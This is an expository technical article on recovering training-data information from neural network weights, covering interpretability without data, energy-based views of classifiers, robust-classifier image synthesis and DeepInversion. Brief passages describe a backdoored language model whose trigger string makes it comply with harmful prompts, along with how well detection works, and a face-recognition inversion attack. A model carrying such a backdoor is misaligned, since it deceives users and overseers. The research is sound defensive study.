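# Recovering information about the training distribution from a network's weights

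## What training leaves in a network, and why interpretation without data is in question

Model inversion is the practice of producing inputs from a trained neural network, usually by adjusting an input until the network responds to it as it does to its training data. Inverting an image classifier can produce pictures that resemble its training photographs, even when the person inverting it has never had them. Engineers use these synthesised inputs to copy or compress networks whose training data they cannot get. For people who study how networks work, the inputs also raise the question of whether an analyst who has a network but no dataset can still explain what the network computes.

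### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Most of these are weights, which multiply one layer's values on the way to the next. Each layer computes new values, called activations, from the values it receives. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. The final layer's outputs are called logits. A classifier, which assigns an input to one of several classes, has one logit per class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A language model has one logit for each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token comes next. It generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating.

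Training sets a network's weights using examples drawn from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute these rates of change, working layer by layer from the output back to the input.

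Nobody designs the computation that training produces, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain it. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. Knowledge of the network's mechanisms must let someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal with it. A mechanism is a part of the computation with an identifiable role in producing the outputs. Researchers break the network into parts, propose a function for each part, and then test the proposals.

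### Why the usual methods need inputs

A network produces activations only when it processes an input, so an analyst who wants to study them must first choose inputs. Sharkey and colleagues describe a common method, which is to run the model on a range of unlabelled inputs, collect the hidden activations and look for structure in them. The most popular tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The SAE must itself be trained on activations from a great deal of text. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google trained SAEs for the company's Gemma 3 language models on text from the same distribution as the models' pretraining data. Researchers outside Google lack that advantage. Transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation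 instead of reconstructing its activations, are trained on up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

Analysts also rely on data to work out what a neuron or feature stands for. They have long done this by looking up the inputs that activate it most strongly and seeing what those inputs have in common, so the answer depends on the collection searched. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. This dependence on the training data is awkward for a method that researchers hoped would find the basic units of a network's computation.

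Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a language model with a backdoor, a trigger string planted during training that makes the model comply with harmful prompts it would otherwise reject. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The analysis separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the sample included 313 harmful prompts carrying the trigger, but failed when it included 10.

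Most attempts to interpret weights directly still rely on data, even though the parameters, together with the network's fixed nonlinear operations, implement the mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. Finding such pieces required running the model on text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) explains that data is needed because a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone do not specify which decompositions match mechanisms the model actually uses. Each decomposition in that paper took 2 billion tokens.

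Weights can sometimes be interpreted without data. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) decomposes the attention-head weights of CLIP without using any images. CLIP maps images and captions into one shared space, so the method can use CLIP's text encoder to name the resulting directions. An ordinary image classifier has no such text encoder.

### Open weights, closed data

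This matters because training data is mostly not released with the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan observe that developers often release weights but keep the full training datasets proprietary. They counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one open model, Llama-2 7B, available for download in July 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, and found that training data was among the topics on which they were least open. Three influential developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. The scores also cover topics such as energy use and usage policies, so they are only a rough guide to openness about data.

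Openness about data also comes in degrees. In *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, Blankvoort (2026) distinguishes a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset, and notes that developers rarely provide all four. Often the data for fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model into, say, an assistant) is public while the pretraining data is not. An analyst who wants to collect realistic activations needs the dataset itself, or enough of the recipe to assemble something close to it, so a list of sources may not be enough.

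Training data can be hard to obtain for reasons besides secrecy. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dreaming to Distill* that datasets of millions or billions of images are hard to store and transfer, and that their owners may be unable to share them for privacy or security reasons.

### How data gets into the weights

The hope that a network might stand in for its missing dataset has a basis in the arithmetic of training. Take one fully connected layer, in which every input value feeds every output value. The layer multiplies a vector of input activations $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $y = Wx$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss $L$ only through the output $y_i$, and a small change in that weight changes $y_i$ by $x_j$ times as much. The chain rule then gives

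$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_j .$$

*Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) arrives at the same product by working backwards through a three-layer network, and uses the name "error" for the first factor. A matrix built this way, with each entry the product of one number from each of two vectors, is an outer product. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore changes the weights by

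$$\Delta W = e\,x^{\top}, \qquad e = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}.$$

Suppose the input is $(1, 0, 2)$ and the error signal $e$ is $(0.1, -0.3)$. The change to the weights is a matrix with rows $(0.1, 0, 0.2)$ and $(-0.3, 0, -0.6)$. Both rows are multiples of the input, and the weights on the middle input do not change because that input is zero.

Training repeats this step many times, and the changes add up. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write the final matrix as

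$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,x_t^{\top},$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix before training and $T$ counts every input the layer processed in training, repeats included. The identity goes back to work on the perceptron in the 1960s. It also describes how the layer treats a new input $x$: the output is $W_0x$ plus a sum of the old error signals, each multiplied by the dot product $x_t^{\top}x$, a measure of how well the old input lines up with the new one. If $x$ is orthogonal to every training input, all those dot products are zero and everything the layer learned drops out of the result. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on a related fact when they observe that weights which read from directions absent in the current activations have no effect on the output.

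In the formula, $x_t$ is the raw example only in the first layer. In deeper layers it is a vector of activations, computed with the earlier layers' weights at that point in training. The exact form applies only to plain gradient descent, because popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight's step separately. The learned changes still come from the data in either case.

Training data is hard to recover from the weights after many updates. After a single step from a known starting point, any nonzero row of the weight change gives the input up to a scale factor. After a million steps, each row is a sum of a million inputs with different multipliers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but a million training inputs and their error signals contain 2 billion numbers, so a great many different training histories would produce the same matrix. Irie and colleagues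 describe training as lossy compression. They also note that the same matrix can equal a much shorter sum of outer products, and that the matrix alone doesn't show which sum corresponds to the training examples.

### Three kinds of recovery

"Recovering the training data" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The most literal meaning, and the one that matters most for privacy, is recovering individual examples, such as a particular photograph or one person's record.

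A network may instead yield properties of the distribution: averages, correlations, what a typical member of a class looks like. Linear networks show that weights can hold these while losing the examples altogether. Train one linear layer with squared error on pairs $(x^\mu, y^\mu)$, using the whole dataset at each step. The total change is then proportional to

$$\sum_\mu (y^\mu - Wx^\mu)\,x^{\mu\top} = \Sigma_{yx} - W\,\Sigma_{xx},$$

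where $\Sigma_{yx} = \sum_\mu y^\mu x^{\mu\top}$ records how the targets vary with the inputs and $\Sigma_{xx} = \sum_\mu x^\mu x^{\mu\top}$ how the inputs vary with one another. The separate examples have disappeared from the right-hand side. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives the learning rule for a linear network with a hidden layer, and the same two matrices govern it. Two datasets that share these matrices would, from the same starting point, produce identical weights, and no method of inversion could tell them apart. Networks in real use are nonlinear and can retain more than correlations, so this is a limiting case.

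The weakest kind of recovery yields inputs that make the network behave as usual but need not look like anything. Yin and colleagues describe images from an earlier method, DAFL, as "unrecognizable". DAFL trains a generator against a fixed classifier, in this case one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A new network trained on the classifier's responses to such images reached 92.22% accuracy on the task, against 95.42% for the classifier itself. That is a good result for copying a network, but a person looking at the images would learn next to nothing about the photographs in CIFAR-10.

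### Learned weights and saved statistics

A trained network's file can hold statistics about its training data as well as weights. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of activations (one of the parallel feature maps in a layer) to a standard mean and variance across a batch of examples. During training, the layer also keeps a running average of each channel's mean and variance, because there may be no batch to average over in later use. Gradient descent does not update these batch-normalisation statistics. They measure how the training data activated each channel, and they are saved with the network, so anyone with the file can look up these properties of the training distribution.

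The distinction affects how widely a well-known claim applies. Yin and colleagues write that widely used deep networks "implicitly encode very rich information" about their training data. They cite these stored averages as evidence, and their method, DeepInversion, uses the averages to generate realistic images. The source of the information hardly matters to an engineer who has downloaded the whole file, but it does matter for a claim about what learning stored in the weights. The evidence also does not carry over to most current language models, which use forms of normalisation that compute their statistics afresh from each input and save no averages of the training data.

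Two other contributions come from outside the network. Inversion methods for images usually include an image prior, a hand-chosen penalty or parametrisation that favours natural-looking results, for instance by discouraging sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Some of the smoothness in a synthesised photograph therefore comes from the designer's choice of prior. The viewer also contributes, since a person who knows that the target class was "dog" will find a dog in a fairly ambiguous picture.

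### From inversion to interpretation

The argument for interpreting networks without external data starts from the success of inversion, in which a researcher uses a trained network and no dataset to produce inputs that resemble the training data. The network is the obvious source of that resemblance, so its weights must encode the training distribution at least in part. If so, the researcher can generate the inputs that interpretability methods require and may not need external data.

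Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this in *FaithfulSAE*. They reason that a pretrained language model has internalised the distribution of its training data, so they use the model as a proxy for that distribution. They sample text from the model, prompting it with only a start-of-text marker, and train SAEs on the activations that this text produces. The procedure is data-free in that it uses no external dataset, but it still requires running the network on the text it generated, unlike methods that only read the weights.

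Each inference in the argument can fail separately. Resemblance to the training data is evidence about the weights only after one discounts what came from saved statistics, image priors and the viewer. Partial recovery may also be insufficient, because an analyst needs synthesised inputs that activate the same mechanisms as real data, including those that real data activates only occasionally. For example, a backdoored model's weights contain its response to the trigger, but a large sample of the model's own text might never contain the trigger string.

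## How a classifier defines a distribution over its inputs

An image classifier computes the probability of each class given an image. To recover the training distribution, we would also want the probability of the image itself. The classifier's logits can be used to estimate this probability, but ordinary training does little to make the estimate accurate.

### From logits to a density

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read a probability over images off any classifier. Write $f(x)[y]$ for the logit of class $y$ on input $x$. The softmax gives

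$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp f(x)[y]}{\sum_{y'} \exp f(x)[y']} .$$

Grathwohl and colleagues treat each exponential as an unnormalised probability of the image and the label together:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{\exp f(x)[y]}{Z},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the total over all images and labels equal to 1. Summing over the labels leaves a probability density for the image alone:

$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_y \exp f(x)[y] - \log Z .$$

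The first term on the right is the LogSumExp of the logits. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the ordinary softmax, so the reinterpretation does not change the classifier's predictions. The unnormalised $p(x)$ is the classifier's implicit density. Nobody can compute $Z$ for realistic images, because it is an integral over every possible image. Comparing the probabilities of two images, or following the gradient with respect to an image, does not require it. Models of this kind are called energy-based. The energy of an input is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised probability, so probable inputs have low energy.

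Suppose a three-class network produces logits $(5, 1, 0)$ for one image and $(2, -2, -3)$ for another. The softmax gives both images the same class probabilities, with about 98% on the first class. Their LogSumExp values are about 5.02 and 2.02, so the implicit density is $e^3$, or about 20, times as high at the first image as at the second.

### Why the classification loss leaves the density open

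Both images in this example would incur the same loss, and that is a general problem. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the image, and add it to every logit. The factor $e^{c(x)}$ cancels in the softmax, but it multiplies the implicit density. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, write this loss as a difference of two energies, $E(x,y) - E(x)$, and the shift drops out of the difference. For any density $q$ whatsoever, setting

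$$c(x) = \log q(x) - \log\sum_y \exp f(x)[y]$$

gives a classifier with the same predictions, the same loss and the implicit density $q$.

A particular trained network still has a particular implicit density, so something other than the loss must determine it. Part of this comes from the last layer, which computes the logits as $Wh(x) + b$ from the features $h(x)$. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 for the correct class. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes. The gradient for $W$ is the outer product of these derivatives and the features, so under plain gradient descent the changes to the rows of $W$ also sum to zero. The sum of the rows therefore keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

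That sum determines the average logit, which is the part of the output that a shift changes. Training changes the features, but the loss never trains the weights that turn them into an average logit. If the average logit is close to zero, the LogSumExp approximately equals minus the average of $\log p(y\mid x)$ over the classes. The implicit density then measures only the classifier's confidence.

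### Three distributions with the same classifier

A one-dimensional example shows how much information is missing. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes. In the first dataset the classes follow normal distributions centred at $+1$ and $-1$, each with variance 1. In the second they are centred at $+2$ and $-2$, each with variance 2. For centres $\pm\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the log-odds of the positive class are

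$$\frac{(x+\mu)^2 - (x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\mu x}{\sigma^2},$$

which is $2x$ in both cases. The best possible classifier is the same for the two datasets.

The logits $(x, -x)$ give these log-odds. Their implicit density is proportional to $e^{x} + e^{-x}$, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from zero, so $Z$ is infinite and the result is not a probability distribution. Adding $-x^2/2$ to both logits produces the first dataset's density, and adding $-x^2/4$ produces the second's. All three pairs of logits give the same loss.

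The variance of the inputs, $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, distinguishes the two datasets, since it is 2 for the first and 6 for the second. But it doesn't distinguish the first from a third dataset, in which $x$ is uniform between $-\sqrt{6}$ and $\sqrt{6}$ and is labeled positive with the probability given by log-odds of $2x$. The third dataset has mean 0 and variance $(2\sqrt6)^2/12 = 2$, the same as the first.

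| Distribution of inputs | Log-odds | Mean | Variance | Average of $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal classes at ±1, variance 1 | $2x$ | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Normal classes at ±2, variance 2 | $2x$ | 0 | 6 | 76 |
| Uniform on $[-\sqrt6, \sqrt6]$ | $2x$ | 0 | 2 | 7.2 |

A perfect classifier and the mean and variance of its inputs are therefore not enough to identify the input distribution. Batch normalisation also stores means and variances, but for many channels of nonlinear features, which narrows the possibilities much further than a single mean and variance can.

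### Training the density directly

To remove the ambiguity, training needs a term for $p(x)$. Grathwohl and colleagues call their version a joint energy-based model (JEM). It maximises $\log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x)$ on the training data. For network parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the second term is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\!\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}\right] - \frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta},$$

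so each step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model's own density. An arbitrary shift $c(x)$ now affects the objective.

Langevin dynamics draws those images by repeatedly moving an image a small step towards lower energy and adding random noise. The noise matters because a distribution's peak can look nothing like its samples. For example, a standard normal distribution over 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value in a 224×224 image, peaks where every number is zero, which is a uniform image. Nearly all samples lie about 388 units from that peak, but gradient ascent without noise would find the uniform image.

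On CIFAR-10, the JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier of similar design, and generated recognisable images of each class. But the density it learned was rough. Given one CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a house number, the model assigned the higher density to the CIFAR-10 image about 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

A JEM learns its density from the training data, so its success shows what a classifier's architecture can store, which may be much more than an ordinary classifier has stored. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) compared the two by training 11 networks with the same architecture and data, moving in equal steps from pure classification to pure density modelling. They then applied Langevin dynamics to images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.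 This shifted the classification towards the object that supplied the shape in networks with a density weight between 0.3 and 0.9, but had a negligible effect in the pure classifier, which suggests that the pure classifier's implicit density had little preference for coherent shapes.

These networks worked on codes from a separately trained autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, so the comparison did not depend on pixels alone. In another set of networks, trained on rendered surfaces, the generated images generally looked more plausible as the weight on the density increased.

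Energy functions can also generate images at larger scales when they are trained to model the density. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) extends this contrastive kind of explicit energy-based training to 256×256 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ordinary classifiers are therefore weak generators at least partly because of their training objective.

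### Partial alignment in ordinary classifiers

The loss permits almost any implicit density, yet the densities of ordinary classifiers do not look arbitrary. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) starts from a related puzzle about the gradient of a class logit with respect to the pixels, which researchers often use as a map of which pixels matter. Adding $c(x)$ to the logits changes this gradient by $\nabla_x c(x)$ and can turn it into anything, but the maps from trained networks tend to highlight sensible regions.

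If all classes are equally common, the gradient of a class logit equals $\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y)$, the direction in which the implicit density of that class rises fastest. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that the maps have structure because this density partly matches the real one. To test this, they increased or decreased the match and observed what happened. Their tool was score matching, which trains a model so that the gradient of its log-density agrees with the gradient for the data. Up to a constant, the objective to minimise is

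$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\left[\operatorname{tr}\nabla_x^2\log p(x) + \tfrac12\lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\rVert^2\right].$$

The first term favours densities that curve downwards around real images, and the second penalises steep slopes there. The researchers trained three 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One used an approximation to this objective, one used only a penalty on the gradient's size, and one used a penalty that worsened the match. They generated images from each network by gradient ascent and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

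| Training of the network | Classification accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With gradient-size penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| With worsened match | 74.87% | 16.40% |

Chance is 1%, so images from the ordinary network contained a good deal of class information. But recognition by another network is a lenient test, because patterns that mislead one classifier often mislead others. None of the images were realistic, and the ordinary network assigned higher density to photographs with added noise than to the originals. In the last row, accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points while recognition fell by 43, so accuracy is a poor guide to the density.

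Srinivas and Fleuret do not establish why ordinary training produces any match. They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, implicitly discourages large input gradients. The strong result for the explicit penalty is consistent with this conjecture but does not show that ordinary training has the same effect.

### Why ascent on a class score usually produces noise

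The simplest way to invert a classifier is to choose a class and repeatedly change an image's pixels to increase that class's score. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, write that with an ordinary network this usually produces a grainy version of the starting image, even when the network confidently assigns it to the new class.

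Part of the reason is that an image has so many pixels. Suppose the gradient of a logit has an average magnitude of 0.01 across the 150,528 colour values of an image. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the logit raises it by about 15, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant. A person would hardly notice this change, but it is enough to alter most classifications.

The training data also leaves many directions unconstrained, because real photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel arrays and ordinary training evaluates the loss only there. Zhu and colleagues plotted the energy of a class around a real CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary classifier's energy was steep and was lowest away from the image, so descending it would tend to lead away from real data.

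The one-dimensional example has the same difficulty even with a perfect classifier. The probability of the positive class always increases with $x$, so ascent moves past the bulk of all three datasets and keeps going until it runs out of steps or reaches a limit the user imposes.

### Images from robust classifiers

Adversarial training changes the outcome. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that causes a misclassification. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst such change within a set limit:

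$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y;\theta)\right].$$

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, found that gradient ascent on a robust classifier's class scores produces recognisable objects without an image prior. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution, then took 60 gradient steps towards the chosen class while keeping the result within a fixed distance of the start. Their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate. The resulting images did better than those of BigGAN, a dedicated image generator, on a measure that rewards confident classification, but much worse on one that compares their statistics with those of real images.

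The researchers fitted each class's starting distribution to real images of that class, so the procedure was not data-free, and the starting images supplied some of the colour and layout. The results also depended on which features the classifier used. One robust network trained to distinguish horses from zebras appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and following its gradient did not turn zebras into plausible horses.

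Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients, and other kinds of robustness produce it too. Kaur and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. Their images resembled the target classes but often lacked global coherence. One image of a solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. With more smoothing, ascent tended to produce a single object instead of scattered parts. Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the training images. Classifiers trained with strong noise yielded recognisable cars, birds and ships. Those trained with weak noise had almost the same accuracy on clean images, but yielded shapes that were hard to identify.

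Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the directions in which a classifier is robust. They assume that images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At any image, a small change can be split into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. For small random noise $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, a first-order approximation gives

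$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big] \approx \sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the output for one class. The same formula holds for perpendicular noise and the perpendicular part of the gradient. A network is therefore insensitive to perpendicular noise, relative to noise in general, exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the surface. Following such a gradient changes an image in ways that real images vary.

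Robust training penalizes sensitivity in all directions, but it can suppress sensitivity in the perpendicular directions with little increase in classification error. Removing sensitivity along the surface increases the error because that sensitivity helps to separate the classes. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the surface with an autoencoder and varied the strength of robust training. Perpendicular sensitivity fell first. Under stronger penalties, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. At an intermediate strength, the classifier's gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise from images. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training must behave this way, and the diffusion model's gradients are only a proxy for the ideal classifier's.

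Their theory also implies that even an ideal classifier can't reveal everything about its training distribution. If each background is equally common behind cats and dogs, the best cat-and-dog classifier's output doesn't depend on the background, so its gradient is zero on the background pixels. Inverting its predictions therefore gives no information about the backgrounds, even though they are part of the training distribution.

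Robust classifiers also have the logit-shift problem. Adversarial training uses a cross-entropy loss on perturbed images, and adding the same $c(x)$ to every logit does not change that loss. Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the energy $E(x,y)$ of adversarial examples for the correct class, while updates to $E(x)$, the energy of the image alone, fluctuated around zero. Recognisable images from a robust classifier are good evidence about the features that separate its classes, but much weaker evidence about how common different images were in training.

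*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the energies of CIFAR-10 images with those of their adversarial versions. The average gap was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier, 5.93 for a JEM and 1.46 for an adversarially trained network. But the JEMs' generated images matched the energies of real images more closely than the adversarially trained networks' did. Combining JEM and adversarial training reduced the adversarial gap to 0.89, and the network could still generate images. As with a JEM, this required training on the density.

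### Direct Ascent Synthesis

An image prior can also produce recognisable images from networks without robust training. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, inverted the image-and-caption model CLIP. Their method represents an image as a sum of components at different resolutions, from a single colour (1×1) to full detail (224×224):

$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \operatorname{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

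Here $P_r$ is an $r\times r$ image, resize enlarges it to 224×224, and tanh keeps pixel values within range. The method adjusts all the components together so that CLIP's vector for the image points more closely in the same direction as its vector for a caption, as measured by cosine similarity. Each step averages over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and noise, and over three CLIP models. After 100 steps, captions such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" yield coherent, varied scenes.

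Fort and Whitaker conclude that CLIP and similar networks contain rich generative knowledge. Their ablation, which tests the method with parts removed, shows how much the result also depends on the procedure. Optimising the pixels directly gives noise-like patterns. Adding random shifts, noise and extra CLIP models gives some structure, but a coherent picture appears only when the multi-resolution components are added too. Fort and Whitaker report that neither these components nor the random shifts and noise are enough alone, and that the extra models help only slightly.

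The components do not exclude any image, since the 224×224 one could represent every picture by itself. They work by changing the path of the optimisation. Let $A_r$ be the matrix that enlarges $P_r$, and ignore the tanh. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the similarity score $S$ then changes the image by

$$\Delta I = \eta\sum_r A_rA_r^{\top}\,\nabla_I S .$$

For the 1×1 component, $A_rA_r^{\top}$ sums the gradient over all pixels and applies the total to each one. For finer components it does roughly the same within small blocks. Broad patterns accumulate across many pixels while fine patterns largely cancel, so the procedure strongly favours broad patterns regardless of which network the gradient comes from.

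One of Fort and Whitaker's main pieces of evidence is the power spectrum of a synthesised image, which gives the strength of the image's patterns at each spatial frequency $f$, the number of cycles across the image. They found that it falls roughly as $1/f^2$, as it does in natural photographs. A rough calculation suggests that the components could produce this slope on their own. The calculation assumes one component at every whole-number resolution. A component of resolution $r$ amplifies the patterns it can represent by about $(224/r)^2$, and it can represent a pattern of frequency $f$ only if $r$ is at least about $2f$. Summing $1/r^2$ over all resolutions from $2f$ upwards gives approximately $1/(2f)$. If the gradient were equally strong at all frequencies, the amplitude of the resulting step would therefore fall as $1/f$ and its power as $1/f^2$. Real CLIP gradients may not be so even,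 but the slope is only weak evidence that CLIP itself encodes the statistics of natural images.

The content of the pictures is better evidence. The components are the same for every caption, so if one caption produces a volcano and another produces Cambridge on a winter night, the difference must come from CLIP. The method can also recover a photograph's main objects, colours and layout from CLIP's 512-number vector for it, though not the fine details.

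The images' appearance depends partly on additional captions that the authors chose. They steered many images away from "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tended to produce written words, and towards phrases associated with polished computer graphics. The evidence is mostly a selection of pictures, and quality varied between runs and captions. Some CLIP models were particularly poor generators for no obvious reason, so the multi-resolution prior does not work equally well with every network.

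## Generating images from batch-normalisation statistics

Researchers can get recognisable images from a classifier by training it robustly or by changing the optimisation, as Direct Ascent Synthesis does. For an ordinary convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the image, they can instead use the batch-normalisation statistics saved with the weights. DeepInversion searches for images whose activations have the same means and variances as those of the training data.

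### Inversion before DeepInversion

Model inversion began in security research. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked face-recognition networks that they had trained on seven pictures of each of 40 people. The attacker has the network and a person's name $y$ but no pictures. The attacker starts from a blank image $x$ and changes it by gradient steps that increase $p_y(x)$, the probability the network gives to $y$.

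Reconstruction worked best on softmax regression, a network with no hidden layers. Online workers saw each reconstruction with five photographs and had to pick the matching person or answer that the person was absent. They were right 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for guessing. Reconstructions from a network with one hidden layer showed only faint outlines of the face, and those from a network with two were considerably blurrier.

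The result for softmax regression follows from its arithmetic. The logit for class $y$ is $w_y^{\top}x + b_y$, which gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_y(x) = w_y - \sum_k p_k(x)\,w_k .$$

Every step adds a combination of weight vectors to the image. Each weight vector is a starting value plus a sum of training photographs, each multiplied by an error signal. The reconstruction is roughly an average of one person's photographs, minus what that person shares with everyone else. Hidden layers make the connection between weights and pixels much less direct.

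In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced the technique now known as DeepDream. It alters noise or a photograph, optionally using an image prior, so that a deep classifier responds strongly to a chosen class. Yin and colleagues argue that its weakness is that it leaves the intermediate layers unconstrained. Activations there can take values that no photograph would produce, and people can easily tell the resulting images are unnatural.

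### The DeepInversion objective

DeepInversion starts with a batch of images $\hat x$ made of random Gaussian noise and gives each image a target label $y$. It holds the network fixed and adjusts the pixels to minimise

$$L(\hat x, y) + \alpha_{\mathrm{tv}}R_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat x) + \alpha_{\ell_2}R_{\ell_2}(\hat x) + \alpha_{\mathrm{f}}R_{\mathrm{feature}}(\hat x).$$

The first term is a classification loss such as cross-entropy, and the coefficients $\alpha$ set the relative importance of the other terms.

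The next two terms form the image prior. Total variation compares the image with copies of itself shifted by one pixel horizontally, vertically and along the two diagonals:

$$R_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat x) = \sum_{s}\lVert \hat x - \operatorname{shift}_s(\hat x)\rVert_2 .$$

Random noise differs greatly from its shifted copies, so this penalty favours smoother images. The term $R_{\ell_2}$ is the length of the vector of pixel values, and penalising it discourages extreme colours.

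The last term compares the batch with the saved statistics:

$$R_{\mathrm{feature}}(\hat x) = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat x) - m_l\rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x) - v_l\rVert_2 .$$

For layer $l$, the vectors $\mu_l(\hat x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat x)$ contain each channel's mean and variance over all images in the batch and all positions within them. The vectors $m_l$ and $v_l$ are the running averages stored in the network's file. A mean and a variance per channel would fully describe the activations only if the activations followed independent Gaussian distributions.

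Suppose a channel's saved mean is 0.3 and the current batch gives 0.1. The penalty falls if the channel's $N$ activations $a_i$ rise on average, and backpropagation finds the pixel changes that achieve this from

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial\hat x} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial\hat x}.$$

The saved mean determines how far the channel should move. The derivatives on the right depend on the weights, which determine what pattern of pixels will move the channel. DeepInversion does this for all the layers at once, so the images have to match the training data in both simple features, such as edges, and complex ones.

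The match applies to the batch as a whole, so one image can activate a channel less than the training average if others activate it more. The saved averages also cover all the classes together, so matching them would pull a batch of only dog images towards the activations of a typical mixture of classes.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues synthesised images in batches of 256, with 2,000 gradient steps per batch. They chose the coefficients that gave the best accuracy in a network trained on the synthesised images. If they measured that accuracy on real photographs, as they did for their final results, the tuning relied on data that someone with only the network would not have.

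### Searching for images that a student gets wrong

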